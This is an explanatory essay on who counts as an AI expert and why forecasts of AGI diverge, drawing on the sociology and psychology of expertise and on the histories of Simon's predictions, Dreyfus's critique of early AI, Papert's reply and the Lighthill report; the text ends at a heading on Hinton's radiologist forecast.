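# Who counts as an AI expert, and why AI experts disagree about the future

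## What an AI expert could be expert in

An AI expert is someone others turn to as an authority on artificial intelligence (AI). Parliaments call such people as witnesses, newspapers quote them and companies pay for their advice. They are often asked when machines will match human general thinking and what will follow when they do. Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. But according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, experts have no consensus on what should qualify, and people also dispute whether some existing system already does.

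Predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ much more than one would expect from specialists in a single field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that he saw AGI "coming into view", but *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) describes academics who doubted it. A forum essay, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds that predictions range over about a century and infers that many of them must be wrong. It is reasonable to wonder whether anyone who disagrees this much with other specialists should be called an expert.

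### The argument that there are no AI experts

A sceptic can put the doubt in four steps.

1. Expertise needs a subject matter.
2. The subject matter of AI is human-like general intelligence in a machine.
3. No machine has human-like general intelligence.
4. So AI has no subject matter yet, and there are no AI experts.

Even if step 3 is true, the conclusion does not follow, as the history of flight shows. Nobody had made a controlled, powered flight in an aeroplane before December 1903, but Otto Lilienthal had published tables of the lift that curved wings produce and had made some two thousand glides in the 1890s. Wilbur and Orville Wright worked from those tables, but their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. They then built a wind tunnel, measured well over a hundred wing shapes and designed their next glider from the results. They were experts in lift, drag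 and control, all of which they could measure, before the aeroplane existed. Fusion power is in the same position today. No power station runs on it, yet physicists predict how a hot plasma will behave in a given magnetic field and test their predictions by running the machine. So step 1 holds only in the weak sense that an expert needs questions with checkable answers, which can exist long before the finished product does.

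In 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Hardly anyone alive then knew more about building gliders, yet the brothers themselves flew a little over two years after that forecast.

Astrology fails in the opposite way. Its subject matter exists, since the planets do have positions, and astrologers calculate them correctly. They also have textbooks and long training. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published a double-blind test in *Nature* in which astrologers received a birth chart and three personality profiles and had to pick the profile of the chart's owner. They were right about one time in three, no better than guessing. A real subject matter and trained practitioners are therefore not enough for expertise. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, includes in its definition that expertise leads to superior performance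 that the expert can reproduce, and astrologers don't meet that condition.

Most people who work in AI work on translation, image recognition, language models, robots or chess programs. These exist, and a person can be measurably better or worse at making them, so Step 2 describes the field poorly.

Vividcomm (2025), a commentary blog, also reaches the sceptic's conclusion, but it argues that expertise means mastering a stable body of knowledge, which the field of AI lacks. Its example is a programmer who in 2016 had mastered recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. By 2019 those skills were nearly obsolete because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had replaced recurrent networks. This example seems weak to me, because the programmer still knew how to train a network, notice when it had merely memorised its data, and keep the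 test data separate. Rapid change is a much bigger problem for forecasters, for reasons discussed below.

A narrower version of the sceptical argument still holds. AGI has never arrived, so nobody has shown superior performance at predicting its date or consequences. This counts against claims to expertise in making those predictions, but not against other claims to AI expertise.

### Four competences under one label

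At least four abilities go by the name of AI expertise:

- building systems that work
- explaining why they work
- forecasting how fast they will improve
- judging what they will do to society

Someone can be skilled at building AI systems without understanding why they work. Batch normalisation rescales the signals passing between the layers of a neural network. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, introduced it in 2015, and it made training much faster. They said it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs steady. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added random noise after the rescaling, so that the distributions shifted again, and the networks still trained well. This suggests that the inventors' explanation was probably wrong, even though engineers everywhere used the technique.

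Forecasting has even less in common with building AI systems. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers charity's review of what five groups expect, points out that a researcher can publish papers by specialising in one type of algorithm. Such work gives no practice in judging trends across the whole field or in calibration, the match between a person's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The review concludes that no experts can say when AGI will arrive, and that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". Company leaders see the next systems first, but their predictions can affect their funding. Practised forecasters know how to handle probabilities but mostly know less about AI.

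People who study AI forecasting seem to accept the division in practice. When Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues assembled a panel to set priorities for their subject in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), they looked mainly for experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and did not select for skill at building AI systems. They invited 32 people, and 15 took part.

AI's social effects depend on wages, law, the habits of firms and the behaviour of states, none of which a person learns by training neural networks. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch: "You have to be careful about who you call an expert." He warns that knowing how to build reactors or neural networks does not qualify a person to judge whether humanity might die out.

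Expertise is uneven in other fields too. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the good snap decisions of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed about most things, including what they call fractionated expertise, in which a professional is skilled at some tasks and unskilled at neighbouring ones. They think this is the rule. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge correctly that a firm will prosper but have no idea whether its shares are underpriced. Both the professionals and the people listening to them find it hard to see where the skill stops.

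### Doing the work, talking about it, and choosing whom to believe

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans treat expertise as something real, which a person has or lacks whatever their title. To sort out who has which competence, they distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough command of its language to discuss the work with those who do it. Collins had spent many years among gravitational-wave physicists, and he later tested his own interactional expertise. Physicists sent written questions to him and to a real colleague and tried to tell from the answers which was which; most could not. Such tests grew into a research method called the Imitation Game, which Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* describes.

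An engineer who trains language models has contributory expertise in building them. A journalist or civil servant who has spent years talking to such engineers may have interactional expertise, which means she can understand why a result matters but could not have produced it. Sound judgement about AI and unemployment, for example, requires contributory expertise in labour economics and at least interactional expertise in AI. Engineers who predict mass unemployment often have only the expertise in AI.

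Collins and Evans also count some people without formal qualifications as experts, calling them experience-based experts. For example, they re-examine Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, who understood their hills and flocks better than the government scientists who came to deal with radioactive fallout from Chernobyl. By the same reasoning, a translator who has watched her clients switch to machine translation, and seen what work they still send her, knows something about the effects of AI that its makers may not.

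Critics of this programme replied that one can tell who the experts were only after a dispute is settled and it is clear whose claims prevailed. Collins and Evans call this the expert's regress. They answer that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so governments have to choose their advisers before the dispute is settled. Lawmakers who want advice on AGI are in that position. But the distinction between contributory and interactional expertise does not exclude astrologers. An astrologer can cast a chart, which is contributory expertise, and can talk competently with other astrologers, which is interactional expertise. The distinction helps to identify who belongs to a practice, but another test is needed to find out whether the practice works.

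In his 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson might choose between two rival experts without fully understanding either. The layperson can look at how each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree, what credentials each holds, what interests might bias them, and how their past claims turned out. This track record is especially valuable because a claim that is too technical to judge today can become one that anybody can check. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but they can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted.

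These kinds of evidence are all rather weak when the question is the date of AGI. Both sides argue fluently. Agreement counts for less when the people who agree share teachers, employers and reading lists, as AI researchers often do. Prizes in AI mostly reward building systems, not forecasting. Company leaders have obvious interests, but well-known doubters also have reputations to protect. Nobody has a track record on this question.

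Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, draws on Goldman's later work to distinguish experts, who must cross an absolute threshold of knowledge in a domain, from authorities, who need only be in a substantially better position than a particular person. An AI researcher who knows what current systems get wrong and why can therefore be an authority about AGI for a newspaper reader without being an expert on when it will arrive. Lange writes about deference to AI systems, but two of his reasons for not deferring apply equally to human advisers: the question lies outside the domain in which the adviser has proved reliable, or a comparably reliable authority disagrees. Both reasons apply to timelines, the field's term for forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level.

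### Regularity and feedback

Kahneman and Klein give the most direct test of whether a competence exists. They say professionals' intuitions deserve trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The person's confidence in an intuition doesn't show whether it deserves trust. A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to give way meets both conditions. A trader who senses that a share will rise does not, because the price would already reflect any reliable public cue.

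Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist James Shanteau. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he noticed that researchers who admired experts had studied different occupations from researchers who did not. As Kahneman and Klein report his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The successful occupations tended to involve predictable outcomes, good feedback and stable subject matter. AI changes quickly, so what a forecaster learned from one generation of systems may mislead her about the next.

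Long-range political forecasting is the standard example of a task where expertise doesn't help. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from highly educated, experienced political experts and found, after about fifteen years, that their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the experts failed because large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

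Tetlock's later research suggests that verdict is too sweeping, at least for short-term forecasts. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011, he and his colleagues had thousands of volunteers put probabilities on the answers to geopolitical questions, most of which were settled within about a year. A small group of generalists, known as superforecasters, stayed well ahead of the rest from year to year. They got their scores within months, so they had feedback that the political experts had lacked. Their skill may not extend to events decades away, and 80,000 Hours doubts that practice on near-term events carries over to distant and radically novel ones.

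A worked contrast shows what the feedback condition means for AI. Take an engineer who has to predict the result of next month's training run, the process in which a model's internal numbers adjust to fit a mass of data. The usual yardstick is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls as computing power C rises, along a curve that engineers commonly write as

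L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

where a, b and c are constants and c is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. The engineer trains several small models, fits the constants to their results and reads the expected loss of the large model off the curve. A few weeks later she has the actual number. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 in this way from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The environment is regular and the feedback is quick and hard to argue with. If she does this every month, she has 120 scored forecasts after ten years.

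The same engineer has no curve for predicting when AGI will arrive. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows at what loss a model could run a company or a laboratory. Her forecast can be checked only once, perhaps decades from now, and people may still dispute whose forecast was right because they disagree about how to test for AGI.

Judging a forecaster's reliability takes many forecasts. If two forecasters both give events an 80 per cent chance, but the events happen 80 per cent of the time for one and 60 per cent for the other, a single forecast is almost no help in telling them apart. After 20 forecasts, the first can expect 16 hits and the second 12, but luck typically moves each count by about two, so the records may still be hard to distinguish. After 120, the expected counts are 96 and 72, luck typically moves each by about five, and the difference is plain.

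Success at the monthly task can even make someone overconfident about long-term questions. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts who get ample feedback on short-term judgements and grow confident, then carry that confidence into long-term judgements, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The engineer may likewise feel as confident about AGI as she does about training runs, where she has earned her confidence.

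Chess lies between these two extremes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data, a scale that everyone accepted and a target two years off. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no metric of progress for high-level machine intelligence, the surveys' term for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

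So theory gives good reason to expect poor forecasts of AGI. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, went looking for them in 2012 in a database of 95 predictions, and found that the experts contradicted one another. Their most quoted result was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, repeated it. That result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, which Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read as recording whether the person was an expert. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, turned up on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions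 again by group:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ. This does not show that the AGI researchers know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

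Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition may not apply to a forecaster who builds an explicit model. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that predictions from models beat predictions from judgement, and Kahneman and Klein agree that simple statistical rules outperform people where the regularities are weak, mainly because rules are consistent. But they say such a rule needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and circumstances unlikely to change in ways that make it obsolete. AGI forecasters disagree about whether these conditions hold. Still, others can criticise the assumptions in an explicit model more easily than those behind a hunch.

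### Closeness and certainty

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the engineers of nuclear missile guidance, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that managers and users one step away from a technology have the fewest doubts about it. They are committed to the technology but don't see how it works. The people who produce the knowledge have more doubts, because they have seen the failed tests and the awkward assumptions. Outsiders who distrust the institution or back a rival technology have the most doubts. The trough is the dip in the middle of the curve when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the technology.

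Climate science offers an example of an expert doubting the models she works with. The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* quotes the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on them. The best counter-evidence also comes from climate science. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes less able than some users to identify the faults of their own models. She also found it hard to distinguish producers from users, since many groups contributed to each model.

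Both findings are relevant to AI. An executive or consultant who presents a laboratory's results may well be surer of them than the researchers who obtained them, so listeners should give that confidence less weight. But builders who voice doubts don't necessarily judge their systems soundly. They may have blind spots that a tester or a customer lacks, and the line between producer and user is blurred in AI too, because developers use their own models every day. People can also use doubt to argue for a policy. An essay at MIT OpenCourseWare about MacKenzie's missile research recounts that people invoked uncertainty about missile accuracy to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for larger warheads.

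### Pace and outcome

Newspapers often sort AI experts into optimists and pessimists, but these labels combine two separate disagreements, one about whether advanced AI will come soon or late and the other about whether it will turn out well or badly. An expert can hold any of the four combinations of these views. For example, someone who expects AGI within three years and expects it to be a catastrophe is an optimist about pace and a pessimist about outcome.

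| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | AGI will arrive within five years, cure diseases and make most people richer. | AGI will arrive within five years, before anyone knows how to control it. |
| Late | AGI is decades away, and schools, laws and jobs will have adapted by then. | AGI is decades away, and whoever owns it will use it to hold power for good. |

These are matters of degree, and many people spread their probabilities over several cells, but many still fall in the mixed cells. Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight the average expert disagrees* describes technologists who dread superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) and think it is imminent. It also reports that more than 100,000 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain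 conditions are met.

Experts can also expect AGI to arrive late and still expect AI to have large effects. In the study that Gizmodo covers, most experts doubted that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade, but the average expert still expected AI to transform society.

The disagreements about AI's pace and its outcome also require different expertise. Pace is mainly a question for people who can build systems and people who can forecast. The outcome depends on whether anyone can explain a system well enough to know what it will do, and on how firms, governments and workers respond to it. An engineer who correctly predicted early on that language models would improve quickly has earned some credibility about pace, but not yet about AI's effects on wages or war.

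## Hubert Dreyfus against the first AI laboratories

Some of the earliest forecasts about AI had deadlines and could be checked by a layperson. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh about his work with Allen Newell. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and hardly anyone knew more about building such programs. Simon said there were already machines that think, learn and create. He then made four predictions for the next ten years, which he and Newell published in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

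### Four predictions and a magazine interview

The first prediction was that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, forty years after the speech, but the match was not for an official title.

Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. Sullivan (1997) scored all four forecasts in a mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, and offered the Robbins problem as the closest match to this one. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether a short list of axioms was enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians could not settle the question for sixty years. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that the axioms were enough. Because a person had posed the question, the program fulfilled only the proof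 half of Simon's prediction, 29 years after his deadline. Programs that both discover and prove important results first appeared in the 2020s.

The third prediction was that a computer would compose music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Sullivan knew of no music that met it. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by the composer Steve Larson and another by David Cope's program EMI, and most of them took the program's piece for the Bach. 1997 is a generous date for the prediction's fulfillment, because it required acceptance by critics.

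The last prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them, has not come true. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon arguing that a program that simulates thought is as much a theory as the differential equations of physics are. Computer models of thought became influential, but most psychologists still state their theories in words.

All four forecasts missed the deadline. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who had read about the program behind the first forecast and laughed at it, because he "knew too much about chess". Knowing chess seems to have been more useful for making a ten-year forecast than knowing the program.

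Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was no more cautious. In his 1967 book *Computation*, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the reporter had misquoted him, but the 1967 forecast was in his own book, and the problem was still unsolved a generation later.

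### The case Dreyfus made

According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI programme that Newell and Simon led there. Dreyfus got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. He taught at MIT and specialised in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as people live it. Dreyfus concluded that the programme was on the wrong track.

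Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by reviewing work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought he saw quick early success followed by a stall in nearly all of them. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. That same year, Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, had written that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they weren't. Five US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in ten years, and Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary, now called the outlook for high-quality automatic translation grim.

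AI researchers called such results first steps. Dreyfus replied that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. To justify the comparison, he needed a reason to think the remaining problems were different in kind, and he looked for one in how people do these tasks.

Dreyfus's main example is a chess player thinking aloud, from a transcript that Newell and Simon had published. The player says he notices that a rook is undefended, then works through moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out", and agreed that a computer could do it. But the player had not found the rook by checking every piece. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves thought that a person considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus said the player had "zeroed in", by which he meant that the whole board, including parts the player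 wasn't attending to, had made one corner look interesting.

From cases like this he drew three abilities that he thought programs lacked:

- fringe consciousness, which lets a person use information without attending to it
- telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones
- tolerance of ambiguity, which lets a person leave a word or a situation only as definite as the task requires

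Dreyfus then tried to show that a digital computer could not do without them. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, its jockey and its past results, but sometimes the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner also matters. A program could never finish examining every such fact, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss the decisive one. If the programmer adds a second program to pick out the relevant facts, that program needs its own way to tell what is relevant, and so on without end. Interpreting language risks circularity instead, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled.

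Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas according to how far they need the three abilities:

| Area | Examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Word-by-word translation, memory games | Success |
| Non-formal | Real translation, riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns | No program at all |
| Simple formal | Nim, draughts, reading a typed page | Success |
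| Complex formal | Chess, go, hard mathematical proofs | Little success |

Dreyfus thought the early successes did not extend to other areas because they all came from the first and third. He thought researchers expected them to extend because they assumed that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps, which he called the associationist assumption. Newell and Simon had compared their General Problem Solver with a person solving the same logic problem and found five places where the two diverged. Dreyfus complained that they reported these exceptions honestly but still announced a general theory.

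Dreyfus also anticipated the objection that a computer could do whatever a brain does, since the brain obeys physics and a computer can solve the equations of physics. He accepted both premises, but answered that a chemical solution settling into equilibrium also obeys equations and doesn't settle by working through them step by step. A computer's ability to simulate a brain would therefore not show that brains compute. The simulation was also impractical, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

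In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) divided the associationist assumption into four. The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on-off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind applies rules to bits of information. The epistemological assumption, which is weaker and matters most to an engineer, is that somebody could write down rules that reproduce what people do, even if people don't follow rules when they act. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each intelligible by itself. Dreyfus rejected all four. He argued that because people have bodies and needs, the objects they meet already mean something to them, and they pick out isolated facts only afterwards.

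### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus's 1965 paper and its sequels at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He said he didn't mind the conclusions, which he said his maiden aunt shared. He objected that people praised Dreyfus without checking his arguments, and that nearly every page of Dreyfus's writing contained a technical mistake.

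Dreyfus thought that a program could play draughts well because it could examine every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead, which no program could do in chess. Papert calculated how long this would take. Looking n moves ahead, with b legal moves at each position, means examining bⁿ sequences. Even with b = 5, which is low for draughts, twenty moves give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion sequences. At a millionth of a second each, choosing a single move would take three years, so the draughts programs could not have been working that way.

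The difference between the games is one of degree. Papert put b, the number of options at each move, at about 7 for draughts and 30 for chess. With the computation needed to look ten moves ahead in draughts (7¹⁰, or about 280 million sequences), a program could look almost six moves ahead in chess (30⁶ is about 730 million). Chess is much harder, but these figures don't show that it belongs to a different area of intelligence.

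Papert also attacked Dreyfus's evidence that the field had stagnated. Dreyfus drew most of his examples from an anthology of early papers published in 1963, so he found early success and little afterwards. He also had not asked what computers a thousand or a million times larger might do. Papert said that Dreyfus's theory "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". He added that the example of the man at the races shows nothing about machines in particular, since people also overlook the goldenrod. Dreyfus had also wrongly accused Simon of hiding his difficulties. The 1962 article behind the charge was about people following written rules for finding chess combinations, and four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon publicly called the existing chess programs mediocre.

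In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. The newsletter of the AI researchers' professional group printed the game under his remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing chess programs as they were in 1965 and had not made a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about the sentence, which is in the present tense and was probably true when he wrote it. But he had also listed chess among the activities where digital computers would have little success, and had said that the limit of what they could do seemed near. Papert argued that if Mac Hack was a significant advance, then the method Dreyfus had used to place the limit so near was unreliable. If it wasn't, because the program was no world champion and didn't think like a person, then Dreyfus had no disagreement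 with researchers who wanted only ordinary competence from a machine.

Dreyfus's loss did not make Simon's forecast correct. The forecast expired that November with no program near the world title. The game also gave no evidence about how people play chess. Deep Blue later beat the world champion by examining about two hundred million positions a second, which no human player does. Dreyfus could therefore be right that masters zero in on promising positions and still be wrong that a machine has to do the same.

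Papert was not much better than Dreyfus at judging how hard a problem was. In July 1966 he drafted a plan for students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer, ending with a program that could name the objects in a scene. The field took more than forty years to achieve that. Dreyfus had singled out pattern recognition as the obstacle to progress in the other areas, and he understood this problem better than the people working on it.

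Relations did improve. In his preface to *What Computers Can't Do*, Oettinger asked AI researchers to correct Dreyfus where he was wrong instead of shouting at him. In the acknowledgements, Dreyfus named Papert among the people whose help, he wrote, had made the book harder to dismiss.

### Lighthill's two months

Dreyfus had readers but no say over research funding, whereas the next outsider to judge the field, Sir James Lighthill, advised a body that funded it. Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked Lighthill for a report to help the council decide which AI projects to support. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. He explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that he wrote as a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

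Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill thought A and C were worthwhile, though progress there had also been disappointing, but he saw little reason to continue with B. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in possibilities that had defeated the early chess programs. Because of it, methods that worked on toy problems broke down on larger ones.

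The council published the report with comments from other scientists in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). One of the commenters was Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory built robots and so stood to lose most. He defended machine intelligence as a subject with its own aims, and in a televised debate that year he could point to Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that picked parts out of a heap and assembled a toy car.

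John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, took part in the same debate and also wrote a *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, in which he noted that Lighthill listed many authors but cited no specific papers. He mainly objected that Lighthill's three categories left out what he considered the field's central work, the study of how problems can be solved, whatever the application and whether or not animals solve them that way. But he conceded that much AI research suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the result without explaining the mechanism.

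The council gave Lighthill's verdict more weight than the replies to it. AI then received little support in Britain for most of a decade, and work continued at only a few universities until the government's Alvey Programme restored funding in the early 1980s. Lighthill needed two months to identify the combinatorial explosion, which was a real obstacle. But he was less well placed to judge whether anyone would find a way round it, and the funding decision depended on that question.

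### Were the experts as a group too hopeful?

Simon and Minsky are famous partly because their public predictions were wrong, so a larger sample is needed to tell whether their colleagues were equally hopeful. The 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed came from a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, made from 1950 onwards. Two researchers had gathered the statements from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year for human-level AI, then subtracted the year it was made.

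More than a third of the answers fell between about 15 and 25 years ahead. This was the most common range for experts, for non-experts, and for old predictions whose dates had already passed. Twenty years is convenient for a forecaster because it is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough away to avoid most of the embarrassment of being wrong. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats the similarity between old and new forecasts as only a weak sign that forecasters were ignoring the evidence.

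The comparison of experts with non-experts depended on the spreadsheet error described earlier. Grace noticed the error because the published data did not divide people into experts and others.

A more serious weakness is that the sample consists mostly of statements people chose to make in public, and someone who expects thinking machines in twenty years has more reason to announce it than someone who expects them in eighty. Michie had polled several dozen computer scientists in the early 1970s, and his results suggest that most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The collection includes the whole poll as one prediction, even though the poll covered far more people than all the individual forecasts from before 1980 put together. If Michie's respondents were typical, the field in 1973 was much more cautious than the spokesmen Dreyfus had been arguing with.

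### Dreyfus after deep learning

In the later paper on famous predictions, Armstrong and colleagues found nothing in Dreyfus's background to suggest familiarity with AI. They regarded him as an intelligent outsider, which made his accuracy more impressive to them. He had been right that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and often for the right reasons, such as the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. They thought his worst mistake was to declare impossible what he had shown only to be hard for the methods of the day. In the forum version, *AI prediction case study 2*, they classed his case as non-expert judgement that relied on philosophical argument and the "outside view", meaning the record of similar efforts.

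One reader who commented on *AI prediction case study 2* observed that "never" is testable and "ever" isn't. A single working machine would refute the claim that no machine will do something, but no number of failures would refute the claim that one eventually will. Dreyfus made the first kind of claim, so he took the greater risk of being proved wrong.

Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple numerical units on examples, settled several of his claims. From about 2012 it replaced hand-written rules in image recognition, then in translation and most other work with language. This bears out Dreyfus's criticism of the rules, because researchers had tried for decades to write down what distinguishes a face or which sense of a word fits a sentence, and their systems kept failing outside narrow settings. He also wrote in his table that people learn non-formal activities from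 well-chosen examples. But he was wrong to put "None" under "kind of program" for those activities, since ordinary digital computers now translate, answer riddles and recognise distorted patterns.

Dreyfus's argument about simulation went wrong because he considered only two ways for a digital computer to match a person. It could follow explicit rules about the task, or it could solve the physical equations of the brain. He did not consider a level in between, where a computer does simple arithmetic on millions of numbers that no one has chosen by hand and that stand for no particular fact or rule. He had even quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon wondering about something like it, a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Dreyfus took this to mean an entirely different machine from the digital computer, but a digital computer could run it as a program.

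Papert's complaint about size now looks very good. Training GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The IBM 7094, a leading machine of the 1960s, did roughly a hundred thousand a second and would have needed about a hundred billion years. No experiment on such a machine could have shown what digital computers in general can't do. But Papert also mocked the "romantic" researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Today's neural networks, including GPT-3, start with random connection strengths and organise themselves through training.

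The later history of chess and go programs is more favourable to Dreyfus than the 1967 game suggests. He had written that both games require global intuition and detailed counting out. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which beat the strongest conventional chess program in 2017, uses a neural network to judge the whole board and a search to examine the moves the network favours. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as its opponent. The network's judgement may not resemble a master's zeroing in, but the combination of methods that Dreyfus described in people works well in a machine.

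Dreyfus's claim about the body is harder to assess. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart compared AI research that manipulated symbols with research that simulated neurons, and judged the second much more favourably. They still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the human brain's structure and had human needs and a body. Language models have none of these, yet they handle context well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that they learned from text written by people with bodies, and that they sometimes fail in ways no person would. The strong claim that a system without a body cannot use ordinary language competently looks false. The weaker claim that such a system will not understand the world quite as people do may be true, but there is no agreed test for it.

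Dreyfus was better informed than the AI researchers on some questions and worse informed on others, though the case is often told as a victory for one side. He knew more about skilled perception, which phenomenologists and gestalt psychologists had studied for decades and most AI researchers had not. He was weakest on what programs could and couldn't do, because he lacked even the interactional expertise to tell a bug or a slow camera from a fundamental limit. Some of his strongest evidence came from insiders. Oettinger and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation and given up hope of doing it fully automatically and well. Dreyfus needed no training in AI to collect their statements, compare them with the forecasts and check the dates.

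## Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

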